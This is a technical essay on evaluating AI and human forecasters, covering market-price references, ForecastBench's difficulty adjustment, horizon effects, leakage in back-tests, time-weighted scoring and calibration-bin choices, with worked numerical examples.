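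When everyone answers the same questions, the choice of reference changes the scores but not the ranking. If the reference is the market price, its Brier score on a question is the same for every forecaster, so subtracting it moves everyone's score by the same amount. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), whose authors build forecasting systems, found that ranking models by their lead over the market gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score in all 25 ForecastBench rounds it checked. The model that copied the price most closely can therefore lead a leaderboard of "edge over the market". The ranking depends on the reference only when forecasters answered different questions, as happens on any benchmark that runs for years.

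### Other contestants as the reference

Metaculus's Peer score compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. If $p$ is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened and $G$ is the geometric mean of the others' probabilities for it, then

$$\text{Peer score} = 100 \times (\ln p - \ln G).$$

Suppose a forecaster says 80% and two others say 60% and 70%. The first forecaster's Peer score is +21 if the event happens and −55 if it doesn't. A hard question lowers everybody's log score, but it also lowers $G$, so the Peer score largely cancels the effect of difficulty.

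Peer scores depend instead on the other contestants. The scores at any moment add up to zero, so the average doesn't move if every contestant improves equally. If the 80% forecast in the example is exactly right, its expected Peer score is 6. If two bots that always answer 50% join the question, the expected score rises to 13, although the forecast hasn't changed. A Peer score from a weak tournament is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same score from a strong one, and the score alone doesn't show how strong the other contestants were.

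The organisers in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* also compared contestants with one another. For each question and day, they rescaled the Brier scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same flaw as averaging skill scores question by question, since the spread of the scores depends on the outcome. Suppose half the contestants forecast 5% and the other half 15%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 if it does. Errors on a No therefore count nine times as much as errors on a Yes, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting about 1%. Subtracting the mean alone would have corrected for difficulty without this incentive.

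### ForecastBench's adjustment, step by step

ForecastBench has to compare superforecasters who answered questions in July 2024 with models that didn't exist then. Every round has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, but some rounds are harder than others. Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance on his test questions, so a raw average could easily rank forecasters by the difficulty of the rounds they entered.

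For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 40% and the answer turned out to be Yes, the difficulty is 0.36. The organisers subtract the difficulty from the forecaster's own Brier score. A forecaster who averages 0.03 on questions where the market averaged 0.02 gets an adjusted score of +0.01. Another who averages 0.12 where the market averaged 0.14 gets −0.02, which is a better adjusted score despite the worse raw score.

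Dataset questions have no market, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from how all the forecasters did. They fit a two-way fixed effects model, in which forecaster $i$'s Brier score on question $j$ is

$$b_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the forecaster's general level and $\gamma_j$ is the question's difficulty. The model can link forecasters who never met, as in this invented example:

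| | Questions from 2024 | Questions from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | |
| Older model | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | | 0.17 |

The older model scored 0.04 worse on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 questions, so the formula treats the 2026 questions as 0.04 harder. The newer model's score of 0.17 on the 2026 questions is therefore equivalent to 0.13 on the 2024 questions, which is 0.03 worse than the superforecasters' score.

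The third step adds back the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, which returns the adjusted scores to a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 over the whole pool. The organisers then average the market and dataset results with equal weight and convert them to the Brier Index, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions.

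Subtracting the market's error keeps the score proper, because a forecaster's report can't change that error. According to Dominus, the method also did well in the institute's own simulations, where the researchers knew each forecaster's true ability and could check each method's ranking against it.

| Method | Rank correlation with true ability |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
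| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

### Where the adjustment can fail

The dataset adjustment assumes that each forecaster's ability stays constant. But a language model's knowledge becomes outdated after its training ends, so it may do worse on later questions even if they are no harder. Suppose outdated knowledge caused half of the older model's decline in the example. The 2026 questions are then only 0.02 harder, the newer model's 0.17 adjusts to 0.15, and its gap to the superforecasters is 0.05 instead of 0.03. This error makes new models look better than they are. The institute limits it by dropping models from the difficulty estimates a year after their training data end, but their knowledge may still become somewhat outdated within that year.

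The market adjustment assumes that a question that is harder for the market is harder for every forecaster by the same amount. This can't hold exactly, because a forecaster who always says 50% would get a different index depending on the questions. On questions where the market price was 50%, the adjusted score would be zero, which converted to an index of 72.3 in August 2026. On questions where the price was near 0% or 100%, the index would be about 43.

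Dominus measured the effect on 423,396 resolved forecasts. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.067 higher, so the adjustment gives too much credit to people who got hard questions. The average forecaster's score relative to the market shifted by 0.035 between near-certain questions and the most uncertain ones, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. For strong forecasters, the shift was only 0.013. When Dominus reweighted for the mix of questions the superforecasters had answered, their lead moved only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so this flaw hardly affects the human comparison. It could still matter for an entrant with few resolved questions if those questions are unusual.

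On market questions, the comparison between 2024 and 2026 also depends on how accurate the market prices were in each year. If prices have become more accurate, beating them by 0.017 is harder now than it was for the superforecasters, and the adjustment understates the skill of today's models. Nobody seems to have measured whether they have.

### Copying the price

The market adjustment makes it possible to calculate the index of a forecaster who submits the market price itself and so adds nothing to it. The leaderboard doesn't display this reference point.

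Copying market prices had already distorted the results once. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ranked first among language models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions.

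In August 2026, Dominus calculated the Brier Index scores a forecaster would get by only copying prices. The prompts contain a price from about ten days before the forecasts are due, and submitting that price scores 70.93. Submitting the price from the due date would score 72.26. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored 70.93 or lower. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above that level, and the best Cassi entry scored 5.67 points above it.

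Dominus then tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions, by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two entries were significantly better than the market, Cassi's by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Chance alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that might plausibly be neither better nor worse than the market.

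Dominus argues that these two deserve to be judged without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as its human standard. The argument is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had named it for topping the same leaderboard on largely the same questions, so it would tend to pass a second test on those results.

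The headline also needs a correction in the other direction. Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the adjusted scores use the price on the due date. Over 3,175 questions, the due-date price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older price in the prompts. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they saw and lost only because the later price reflected ten more days of news. The institute defends using the later price for the tournament leaderboard, arguing that entrants there have tools and can look it up.

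#### What the price is worth

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. Seeing the price raised the Brier Index in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price, barely above the score of a constant 50% forecast, and 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying the price. The comparison covers only the benchmark's own models, and Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't show how an outside entrant arrived at it.

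Vaticinus Research tested whether a model's forecast contains information that the price lacks. It fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the price, added the model's forecast, and measured how much more probability the expanded formula gave to what happened. Over 370,972 forecasts, the gain was about 0.1%, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026. For the superforecasters in the July 2024 round, the gain was about 9%.

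The human figure comes from one round, in which 23 superforecasters had answered at least 20 of 56 market questions. Vaticinus Research presents it as a check that the method can detect a contribution at all. The result for plain models may not apply to elaborate systems like Cassi's. Outside entries that did their own research scored modestly higher, though the researchers consider that evidence fragile.

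### The drifting index

The superforecasters have not made a forecast for ForecastBench since July 2024, yet their index on market questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026. Dominus traced the fall to the third step of the adjustment, in which the organisers add the average difficulty of the question pool to every forecaster's score. That average rose by 37% as more questions resolved.

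| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of market questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for submitting the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' lead over that price | 4.0 | 3.3 |

The ranking on any one day is unaffected because everyone's score moves together, but comparisons across dates are misleading. Setting the superforecasters' 80.3 from April against Cassi's 76.6 from August would put the humans almost four points ahead, although Cassi was one point ahead on the August scale.

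Ratios between scores are also unreliable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, converted the indices of the superforecasters and the best AI system back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. With the August average, the same indices would convert to 0.060 and 0.079, a difference of 33%. The gap in Brier points is the same in both cases, so it is safer to quote. Dominus recommends publishing the unscaled score relative to the market and adding a line to the chart to show what copying the market would score.

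### The dispute over the 2024 human baseline

In July 2024, the superforecasters and the models answered the same questions. A presentation by the ForecastBench (2025) team reported Brier scores of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median and 0.121 for the general public's median over 498 questions. Since then, the comparison between superforecasters and models has relied on the adjustment for question difficulty. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so their relative standing was extrapolated entirely through models that came in between.

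Good Judgment, which has a commercial stake in the answer, objects that this compares AI systems with forecasts people made two years ago. It also objects that the 2024 panel answered many questions under time pressure, mostly alone and with little chance to update. It says the organisers assigned three superforecasters to each question and about eight answered on average, while even its basic commercial projects use sixteen or more, who work in teams and revise their forecasts. It adds that the templates behind the dataset questions were new to the panel in 2024 but are now public, so developers can tune their systems to them.

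These complaints limit what parity means more than they refute it. The institute claims parity with one panel's median, and a better-organised panel would probably have been more accurate. A commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a human crowd is unfair to the model because averaging forecasts removes some of their individual errors. That objection doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which is itself an ensemble.

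Repeated attempts are a more serious problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster's warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of them had dropped back as more questions resolved.

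The human benchmark is uncertain. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, or an index of 72.6 to 79.6 on the August scale. Cassi's 76.6 is well inside that range, and a score at the bottom of it is barely better than the score from submitting the due-date price. The human data include only 57 resolved market questions, so more AI data cannot narrow this interval much.

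The Forecasting Research Institute made several of these points when it announced parity. It noted the weakening extrapolation and warned that the results may shift as questions resolve and that the overlapping intervals fit parity better than AI superiority.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), a blog post of 19 November that drew on conversations with people at the institute, still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans. Good Judgment expects that repeating the 2024 format would only reset the clock.

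Metaculus avoids the extrapolation because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in each round. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals had won every round by a large margin. But the spring and summer rounds of 2026 ended in the near-ties that Wilson reported, so a frozen baseline can't fully explain parity. Metaculus's professionals are also a different group and answer a different mix of questions, so their results can't show how a fresh superforecaster panel would do on ForecastBench.

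Good Judgment also points to a test by the *Financial Times* on US interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The firm says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they kept the probability of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. On a single meeting, a forecaster who knew no more than the market but gave a more extreme probability would have looked just as good.

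### Reference forecasts in meteorology

Meteorologists state the reference along with the skill score, because a skill of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what the forecaster was compared with. They also try to use the simple reference that is hardest to beat, which they can calculate for a quantity that varies around a stable average. Let $r$ be the correlation between today's value and the value on the target date. In units of the quantity's variance, the expected squared error is 1 for climatology and $2(1-r)$ for persistence, so persistence is harder to beat when $r$ is above 0.5. A blend that adds $r$ times today's departure from the average to the average itself has an expected squared error of $1-r^2$, which is never larger than either. Allan Murphy recommended such a blend as a reference in 1992.

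| Correlation $r$ | Climatology | Persistence | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.99 |

A model with an error of 0.5 has a skill score of 0.5 against climatology in every row. Against persistence, its skill score is −1.5 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.72 when it is 0.1. Always comparing with climatology would overrate the model on slow-moving quantities, and always comparing with persistence would overrate it on fast-changing ones.

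A reference that is hard to beat can also hide real information in a forecast, as the climate scientist Simon Mason pointed out in 2004. Suppose an event's base rate is 30%. On half the days the true chance is 25% and a forecaster says 10%. On the other half it is 35% and the forecaster says 50%. The forecaster can tell the riskier days from the safer ones but exaggerates the difference. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.23, against 0.21 for climatology (always forecasting the base rate), which gives a skill score of about −0.10. A reader who saw only the negative skill score might discard forecasts that would become useful after recalibration, so publishing a measure of discrimination as well helps.

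A base rate calculated from the questions being scored has a better expected Brier score than one estimated from independent data. If the true rate is $p$, a base rate from the same $n$ questions has an expected score of $p(1-p)(1-1/n)$, and one from $n$ earlier cases has an expected score of $p(1-p)(1+1/n)$. With 20 questions in a category, the first is expected to score 5% better than the true rate and the second 5% worse. Only the second could have been issued as a forecast at the time, and using more earlier cases brings it closer to the true rate.

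ForecastBench's closest equivalent to a hard reference is Kevin Murphy's base-rate forecast, which uses the market price on market questions. Over two rounds in autumn 2025, its overall Brier Index, the average of its market and dataset indices, was 69.9. Cassi's entry scored 70.8 on the same questions. Grok was 1.4 points ahead of the reference on the round it entered, and Foresight was 1.5 points behind. None of the three gaps was statistically significant. Only Murphy's agent, at 73.3, clearly beat the reference.

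## The time between forecast and outcome

Today's value is less useful for predicting the outcome when the target date is further away, so a persistence forecast, which assumes that today's value won't change, is a much weaker baseline for next year than for next week. The horizon also affects forecasters' errors, their ranking, and which of their forecasts an organiser can score.

### Why error usually grows with the horizon

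Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance today and expects next month's news to move that to either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. The expected Brier score is 0.25 today and will be 0.16 next month, whichever way the news goes. In general, if $p$ is a well-calibrated forecaster's probability now and $p'$ is the same forecaster's later probability,

$$E[p'(1-p')] = p(1-p) - \text{Var}(p').$$

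The expected penalty falls by the variance of the update, which can't be negative. A calibrated forecaster should therefore expect to score at least as well on any one event with a later forecast as with a current one.

The rule is about a single event seen from different dates. Questions with different deadlines are about different events, and a later deadline doesn't always make a question harder. Suppose a volcano has a 1% chance of starting to erupt in any given week. These are the scores of a forecaster who knows that:

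| Will it erupt within... | Chance of Yes | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week? | 1% | 0.010 |
| 6 months? | 23% | 0.177 |
| 69 weeks? | 50% | 0.250 |
| 10 years? | 99.5% | 0.005 |

If a share price moves up or down at random each day, the spread of possible prices grows with the square root of the number of days, so the best possible CRPS for a forecast of the price is ten times as large at 100 days as at one day. But the best possible Brier score for a yes/no forecast of whether the price will be higher than today's is 0.25 at every horizon.

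ForecastBench-Sim shows the same contrast. In the city-building game, Lee and colleagues found that the average excess error on numeric questions rose from 0.028 at 3 game years to 0.050 at 10. In Freeciv it more than doubled between 30 and 150 turns ahead. In the epidemic simulator, forecasts of infections after a vaccination campaign were off by an average of 153 people at 20 days and 191 at 40 days, and 19 of 23 models did worse at the longer range.

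The error on yes/no questions in the city-building game did not rise with the horizon, because the mix of questions changed. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 3% chance over 3 years, which puts it in the rare set, and a 10% chance over 10 years, which puts it in the mid-range set. The yes/no scores at 3 and 10 years therefore cover different kinds of event.

### One average over several horizons

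Suppose a model's skill is 40% on questions that settle within a week and zero on questions that settle in six months. Its average skill is 36% if 90% of the questions are short-term and 20% if half are. The model is the same in both cases, and neither average matches its skill at either horizon.

Those figures average the skill at the two horizons. Adding up the errors before calculating skill gives a different result, as it does for groups of questions with different base rates. If the reference forecast has a Brier score of 0.10 at one week and 0.25 at six months, the model scores 0.06 and 0.25. Its overall skill is then 31% when 90% of the questions are one-week questions and 11% when half are.

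Adjusting for question difficulty corrects for questions being harder on average when their outcomes are further away, but not for a system forecasting better than its rivals one week ahead and worse six months ahead.

### Which questions settle first

A system that joined a benchmark a month ago can have results only for horizons of up to a month. In April 2026, Good Judgment pointed out that the settled questions on ForecastBench skewed towards the shortest horizons. The questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024 have had more than two years to settle, so comparing the superforecasters with a system that entered this autumn means comparing results over many horizons with results over short ones.

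If AI systems are strongest at short range, as Good Judgment believes, each new one will look best soon after it enters. That might partly explain why three Google DeepMind models stayed above the superforecasters only briefly in spring 2026. Good Judgment attributed this to noise in a small sample, which is also plausible. Scores for each forecast horizon would help separate the two explanations.

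Questions about whether something will happen by a certain date create a worse problem, because they settle early only if the event happens. Suppose an organiser asks 100 questions with a one-year deadline, and each event has a 40% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. After three months, about ten questions have settled, all of them Yes.

| Forecaster | Brier score after 3 months (10 questions) | Brier score after a year (100 questions) |
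|---|---|---|
| Says 40% every time, correctly | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Says 90% every time | 0.01 | 0.49 |

This is the forecaster's dilemma again, except that the timing of resolution, rather than a person's choice, determines which cases are scored. Questions about whether something will last have the opposite bias, since they settle early only when the answer is No. An organiser can avoid both biases by waiting until each question's original deadline to score it.

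#### Back-tests

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers use back-tests, in which a model forecasts from a past date and the researchers already know the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues showed that knowing a question has settled can reveal its answer. Their example is a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 and that the question has settled can infer that the answer is No.

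A question set that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 had this problem. It contained questions that settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could only have settled by January 2024 if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in the set could be deduced this way, as could at least 10% in a 2025 set from another group.

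If giveaways make up 10% of the questions, a system with no other skill can improve its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18 by spotting all of them. That would look like a skill of 10%, about six times GPT-5's edge over the market on Prophet Arena. Training on giveaways would also teach a model that a distant deadline usually means Yes.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if organisers could have checked every possible answer by the time of the test. This rule removes the question about Sudan, because a No could not be confirmed until 2036. It also limits the horizon, since a test in late 2026 that starts from January 2025 can only include deadlines within about two years of that date.

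The choice of forecast date can also leak information. In *Hindcast* (2026), a benchmark that replays past prediction markets, models forecast from the day before each market closes, or from the last day of the archive if that is earlier, so the results are mostly for one-day forecasts. If organisers count back from the day a market actually closed, the forecast date can reveal the outcome. Suppose a market on whether something will happen by December closes in March because it happened. A model that knows the rule and sees a forecast date in March can infer a Yes. Counting back from the scheduled deadline avoids this.

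### Rankings that change with the horizon

In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues collect several forecasts of each event, scheduling each later one halfway between the previous forecast and the closing time. If the first comes eight days before closing, the rest come at four days, two days, one day, 12 hours, 6 hours and 3 hours. Four of the seven fall within the last day, so an average that weighted them equally would mostly measure short-range forecasting.

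Both the models and the market price became more accurate as the outcome approached. Several leading models beat the price when they forecast far in advance, but the price was more accurate near the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at combining background knowledge when there is little news, while traders react faster to breaking news. GPT-5 nearly tied the market over all forecasts, perhaps because it was ahead on early forecasts and behind on late ones.

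The changing mix of events could also explain part of this. Three quarters of the events were in sports, and if markets on single games open only a few days ahead, the long-range forecasts would mostly be about other subjects. Following one fixed group of events from the first forecast to the last would show whether the mix matters.

Because of this pattern, Yang and colleagues compare models with the market price from the same moment, since a raw Brier score mixes skill with how predictable the event was at that point. They also exclude forecasts from the last three hours, which depend mainly on access to live information.

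#### Economic releases

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of horizon affects a ranking. From November 2025 to March 2026, four AI systems with web search estimated sixteen US economic indicators, such as inflation and new home sales, every hour until the official release.

The headline score measures whether a system improved on the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists. The researchers convert each system's disagreement with the economists into a predicted stock market move, based on how the market reacted to past surprises. They compare this prediction with what the market did around the release. A system that matches the economists scores 0, and a perfect one scores +1. The headline score uses each system's last estimate before the release. As a check, the researchers also use the median of each system's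 estimates from the previous day and the economists' forecast as it stood at the end of that day.

| System | Last estimate | Median of the day before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.132 |
| Statistical baseline | −0.118 | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.168 |

The top two systems swapped places, though the gap between them was well within the margin of error both times. Claude fell much further. Its squared error in predicting the market rose from 6% to 30% above the economists', which put it behind a simple statistical method that makes one estimate weeks ahead and never updates it.

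Zhao and colleagues read this as a sign that Claude's last estimates used information that arrived late, but another of their checks suggests that luck may also have played a part. When they averaged the scores of each system's five most recent estimates, which go back about six hours, Claude's score dropped to −0.101. News can arrive within six hours, but a system whose estimates jump around from hour to hour could also have been lucky with its last one. Either explanation would make a ranking based on a single moment fragile.

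The same study shows how a reference forecast can have the wrong horizon. Bloomberg usually starts publishing the economists' forecast in the last week before a release. To chart errors over a longer period, Zhao and colleagues also used the first published figure for earlier dates. They therefore compared a model's estimate from three weeks before a release with a figure that economists produced about two weeks later, which makes the model look worse at long range than it was.

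Rankings also changed with the length of the forecast in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (2026), which tested predictions of power cuts. GPT-4.1 mini was the best language model at 3 and 6 hours ahead, and the larger GPT-4.1 was the best at 12 hours, though the margins were small. Adding a weather forecast raised the score of LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning method, by 4.2% at 3 hours and 9.8% at 12 hours. A test that covered only the next 3 hours would have understated the benefit of the weather forecast at 12 hours.

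### Skill plotted against lead time

Weather centres publish scores separately for each lead time and often describe progress in days instead of points. ECMWF's best-known measure uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, which shows the large-scale flow of the atmosphere. Forecasters calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual departures of this height from normal. The correlation is near 100% for tomorrow's forecast and declines with lead time. ECMWF reports the lead time at which it drops below 80%, and calls the figure for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics a primary headline score.

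The level is a choice, and the centre is open about it. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) gives the lead time at which the skill of rainfall forecasts on the SEEPS score drops below 45%, a level the centre picked because forecasts reach it at three to four days. For probability forecasts of rain, the centre uses a CRPS skill score of 10%, which they reach at about seven days. The slides *ECMWF's forecast performance* (Haiden, 2024) use a CRPS skill score of 50% for the ensemble's temperature forecasts about 1.5 kilometres up.

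Measuring forecast improvements in days makes them easy to understand. Haiden and colleagues put the best AI weather models about a third of a day ahead of ECMWF's physics-based model, meaning that an AI forecast is about as accurate as a physics-based forecast of the same weather made eight hours later.

Scoring each lead time separately shows differences that an average would hide. An upgrade in November 2024 improved the CRPS of winter temperature forecasts in the northern hemisphere by 11% one day ahead but only 2% ten days ahead. Germany's weather service has the best temperature forecasts at short range, and ECMWF has the best from a few days out. The physics-based model has smaller errors in tropical cyclone intensity than ECMWF's AI model up to about four days ahead, and larger errors after that.

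Haiden and colleagues also score forecasts from ERA5, a version of the system that ECMWF keeps unchanged, over the same dates to distinguish better forecasts from easier weather. The skill of ECMWF's rainfall forecasts started to decline in 2022, but ERA5's declined too, so the likely cause was the weather.

#### What carries over to AI benchmarks

A benchmark could publish the same kind of curve. Suppose two models have these skill scores against a common reference:

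| Horizon | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 40% | 30% |
| 30 days | 28% | 26% |
| 90 days | 12% | 22% |
| 180 days | 2% | 15% |

If "useful" means a skill of at least 20%, linear interpolation between these points gives A a range of about 60 days and B a range of about 116. With a threshold of 30%, A's range is 26 days and B's is 7. Organisers should therefore publish the whole curve and fix the threshold before they see any results. ECMWF chooses a threshold that skill reaches at the lead times people care about, and that approach would work here too.

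Benchmarks of AI forecasting can also use a frozen reference, but an old language model is a poor candidate because its knowledge goes out of date. A fixed statistical method that receives fresh data each round is a closer equivalent to ERA5.

The nominal horizon also understates how far ahead a model is forecasting if it cannot search. If its training data end in January and it answers in July about an event one week later, it is forecasting about six months ahead. Its skill at 7 days and at 30 days will look similar, because both are long-range forecasts. Organisers could plot the skill of such models against the time since their training data ended.

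The biggest difference from weather forecasting is how long results take to arrive. Weather forecasters get a new result for every lead time every day, and most of their curves end at about two weeks. A benchmark needs six months to score a new model's six-month forecasts, and by then the developer has probably released another model. It is better to leave the six-month point blank than to use the one-week results in its place.

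### Forecasts that change before the outcome

In many tournaments, people can revise their forecasts until a question settles, and organisers average the Brier scores over the days. If the average starts from a person's first forecast, people can improve their scores by waiting to join. Suppose an event happens after four weeks, and a forecaster gave it 50%, 60%, 80% and 95% in successive weeks. The average Brier score is 0.113. If the same person had joined in week three and made the same last two forecasts, it would be 0.021.

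In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) describe a partial remedy of filling in the group's average forecast for the days a forecaster missed. They argue that forecasters can still gain by waiting, because the group's forecast also improves with time. They propose giving later errors more weight, because a mistake just before the outcome, when good information is plentiful, is stronger evidence of poor judgment than a mistake months earlier.

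With weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for the four weeks, the forecaster above scores 0.070. Someone who gave the same four probabilities in reverse order, from 95% down to 50%, scores 0.156. Under an unweighted average, both score 0.113.

Schuler and colleagues compared scores using data on 498 questions and 9,694 forecasters from a four-year geopolitical tournament. They recommend weights that rise linearly, partly because this version gave superforecasters better scores than the alternatives. That is weak support, since the tournament had identified superforecasters by their Brier scores. Under the new score, training in probability and working in teams, which earlier research had found helpful, no longer clearly improved results.

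The case for giving late forecasts more weight is even weaker for AI systems. Yang and colleagues discard the last three hours because forecasts from then measure access to news, while Schuler and colleagues give the final days the most weight. Someone who wants early warning of a crisis would weight the first weeks most. Any of these weightings can reward honest forecasts, so an organiser should choose one according to when readers need to act. Subtracting the market's Brier score at each moment would also remove most of the change in difficulty, so the weights would have less of it to correct for.

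However, the weights must not depend on the outcome, and in a plain average over the days a question was open, they do. Suppose a question has a two-month deadline and closes early if the event happens. A forecaster believes the event has a 20% chance of happening in the first month and a 10% chance of happening in the second. The first month's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens in that month, but only half the score otherwise. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 42% in the first month, not the 30% they believe. If the organiser always divides by the scheduled two months and counts the time after an early settlement as zero error, the best report is 30% again.

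## Calibration bins, correlated questions and sample size

Many benchmarks publish a measure of calibration next to the average score, and calculating it requires choosing another set of bins, which group the forecasts instead of the outcomes. Checking whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time is hard when few forecasts are exactly 30%, so analysts usually sort forecasts into ranges such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each range, they plot the share of events that happened against the average forecast. This calibration curve lies on the diagonal if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

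The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. If bin $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, with an average forecast of $\bar f_k$ and a share $\bar o_k$ of events that happened, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|\bar f_k-\bar o_k| .$$

### Same forecasts, different bins

Suppose forecasters J and L each answer 400 questions.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Questions | Happened |
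|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10% | 100 | 20% |
| J | 30% | 100 | 20% |
| J | 70% | 100 | 80% |
| J | 90% | 100 | 80% |
| L | 15% | 200 | 20% |
| L | 85% | 200 | 80% |

With three equal bins, J's 10% and 30% forecasts share a bin. They average 20%, which matches how often the events happened, so J's ECE is 0, better than L's 0.05. With four equal bins, J's forecasts fall into separate bins and J's ECE rises to 0.10, worse than L's, which stays at 0.05. L's Brier score, which doesn't depend on these bins, is slightly better than J's (0.163 to 0.170).

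The placement of bin edges can change the ECE even when the number of bins stays the same. Suppose a model answers 10% on 100 questions, of which 5 happen, and 20% on another 100, of which 25 happen. With five bins, each 20 points wide, a forecast of exactly 20% falls on an edge. If it goes into the lower bin, the two groups' errors cancel and the ECE is 0. If it goes into the upper bin, the ECE is 0.05. Models that answer in round numbers will often give forecasts that fall on bin edges.

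A small change in the number of bins can alter the calibration curve for real forecasts too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three very different curves. They found that putting the same number of forecasts in each bin often still leaves the curve unstable, typically because several identical forecasts fall on a boundary.

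More bins also raise the ECE of a perfect forecaster. In a bin with few forecasts, the share of events that happened will miss the true probability by chance, and the ECE counts every miss as an error. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose answers are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the expected ECE is about $0.31\sqrt{K/N}$ with $K$ bins:

| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
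| 300 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster could therefore have an ECE of 0.06 on a set of 300 questions, the size of KalshiBench. Two published ECEs are comparable only if they use the same bins and similar numbers of questions.

### Repairs from weather statistics

A calibration curve should show how far chance alone could move each point. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, show this with consistency bars. Their method assumes that every forecast probability is correct, simulates an outcome for each forecast, and recalculates the curve. After many repetitions, the bar for each bin covers roughly the middle 90% of the simulated results.

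If a bin holds 20 forecasts of 30%, a calibrated forecaster will see between 3 and 9 of the events happen about nine times out of ten. The 90% bar for that bin therefore runs from 15% to 45%, and an observed 45% is weak evidence of miscalibration. With 200 forecasts, the bar narrows to roughly 25% to 35%. A curve with ten bins and 90% bars should have about one point outside its bar even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

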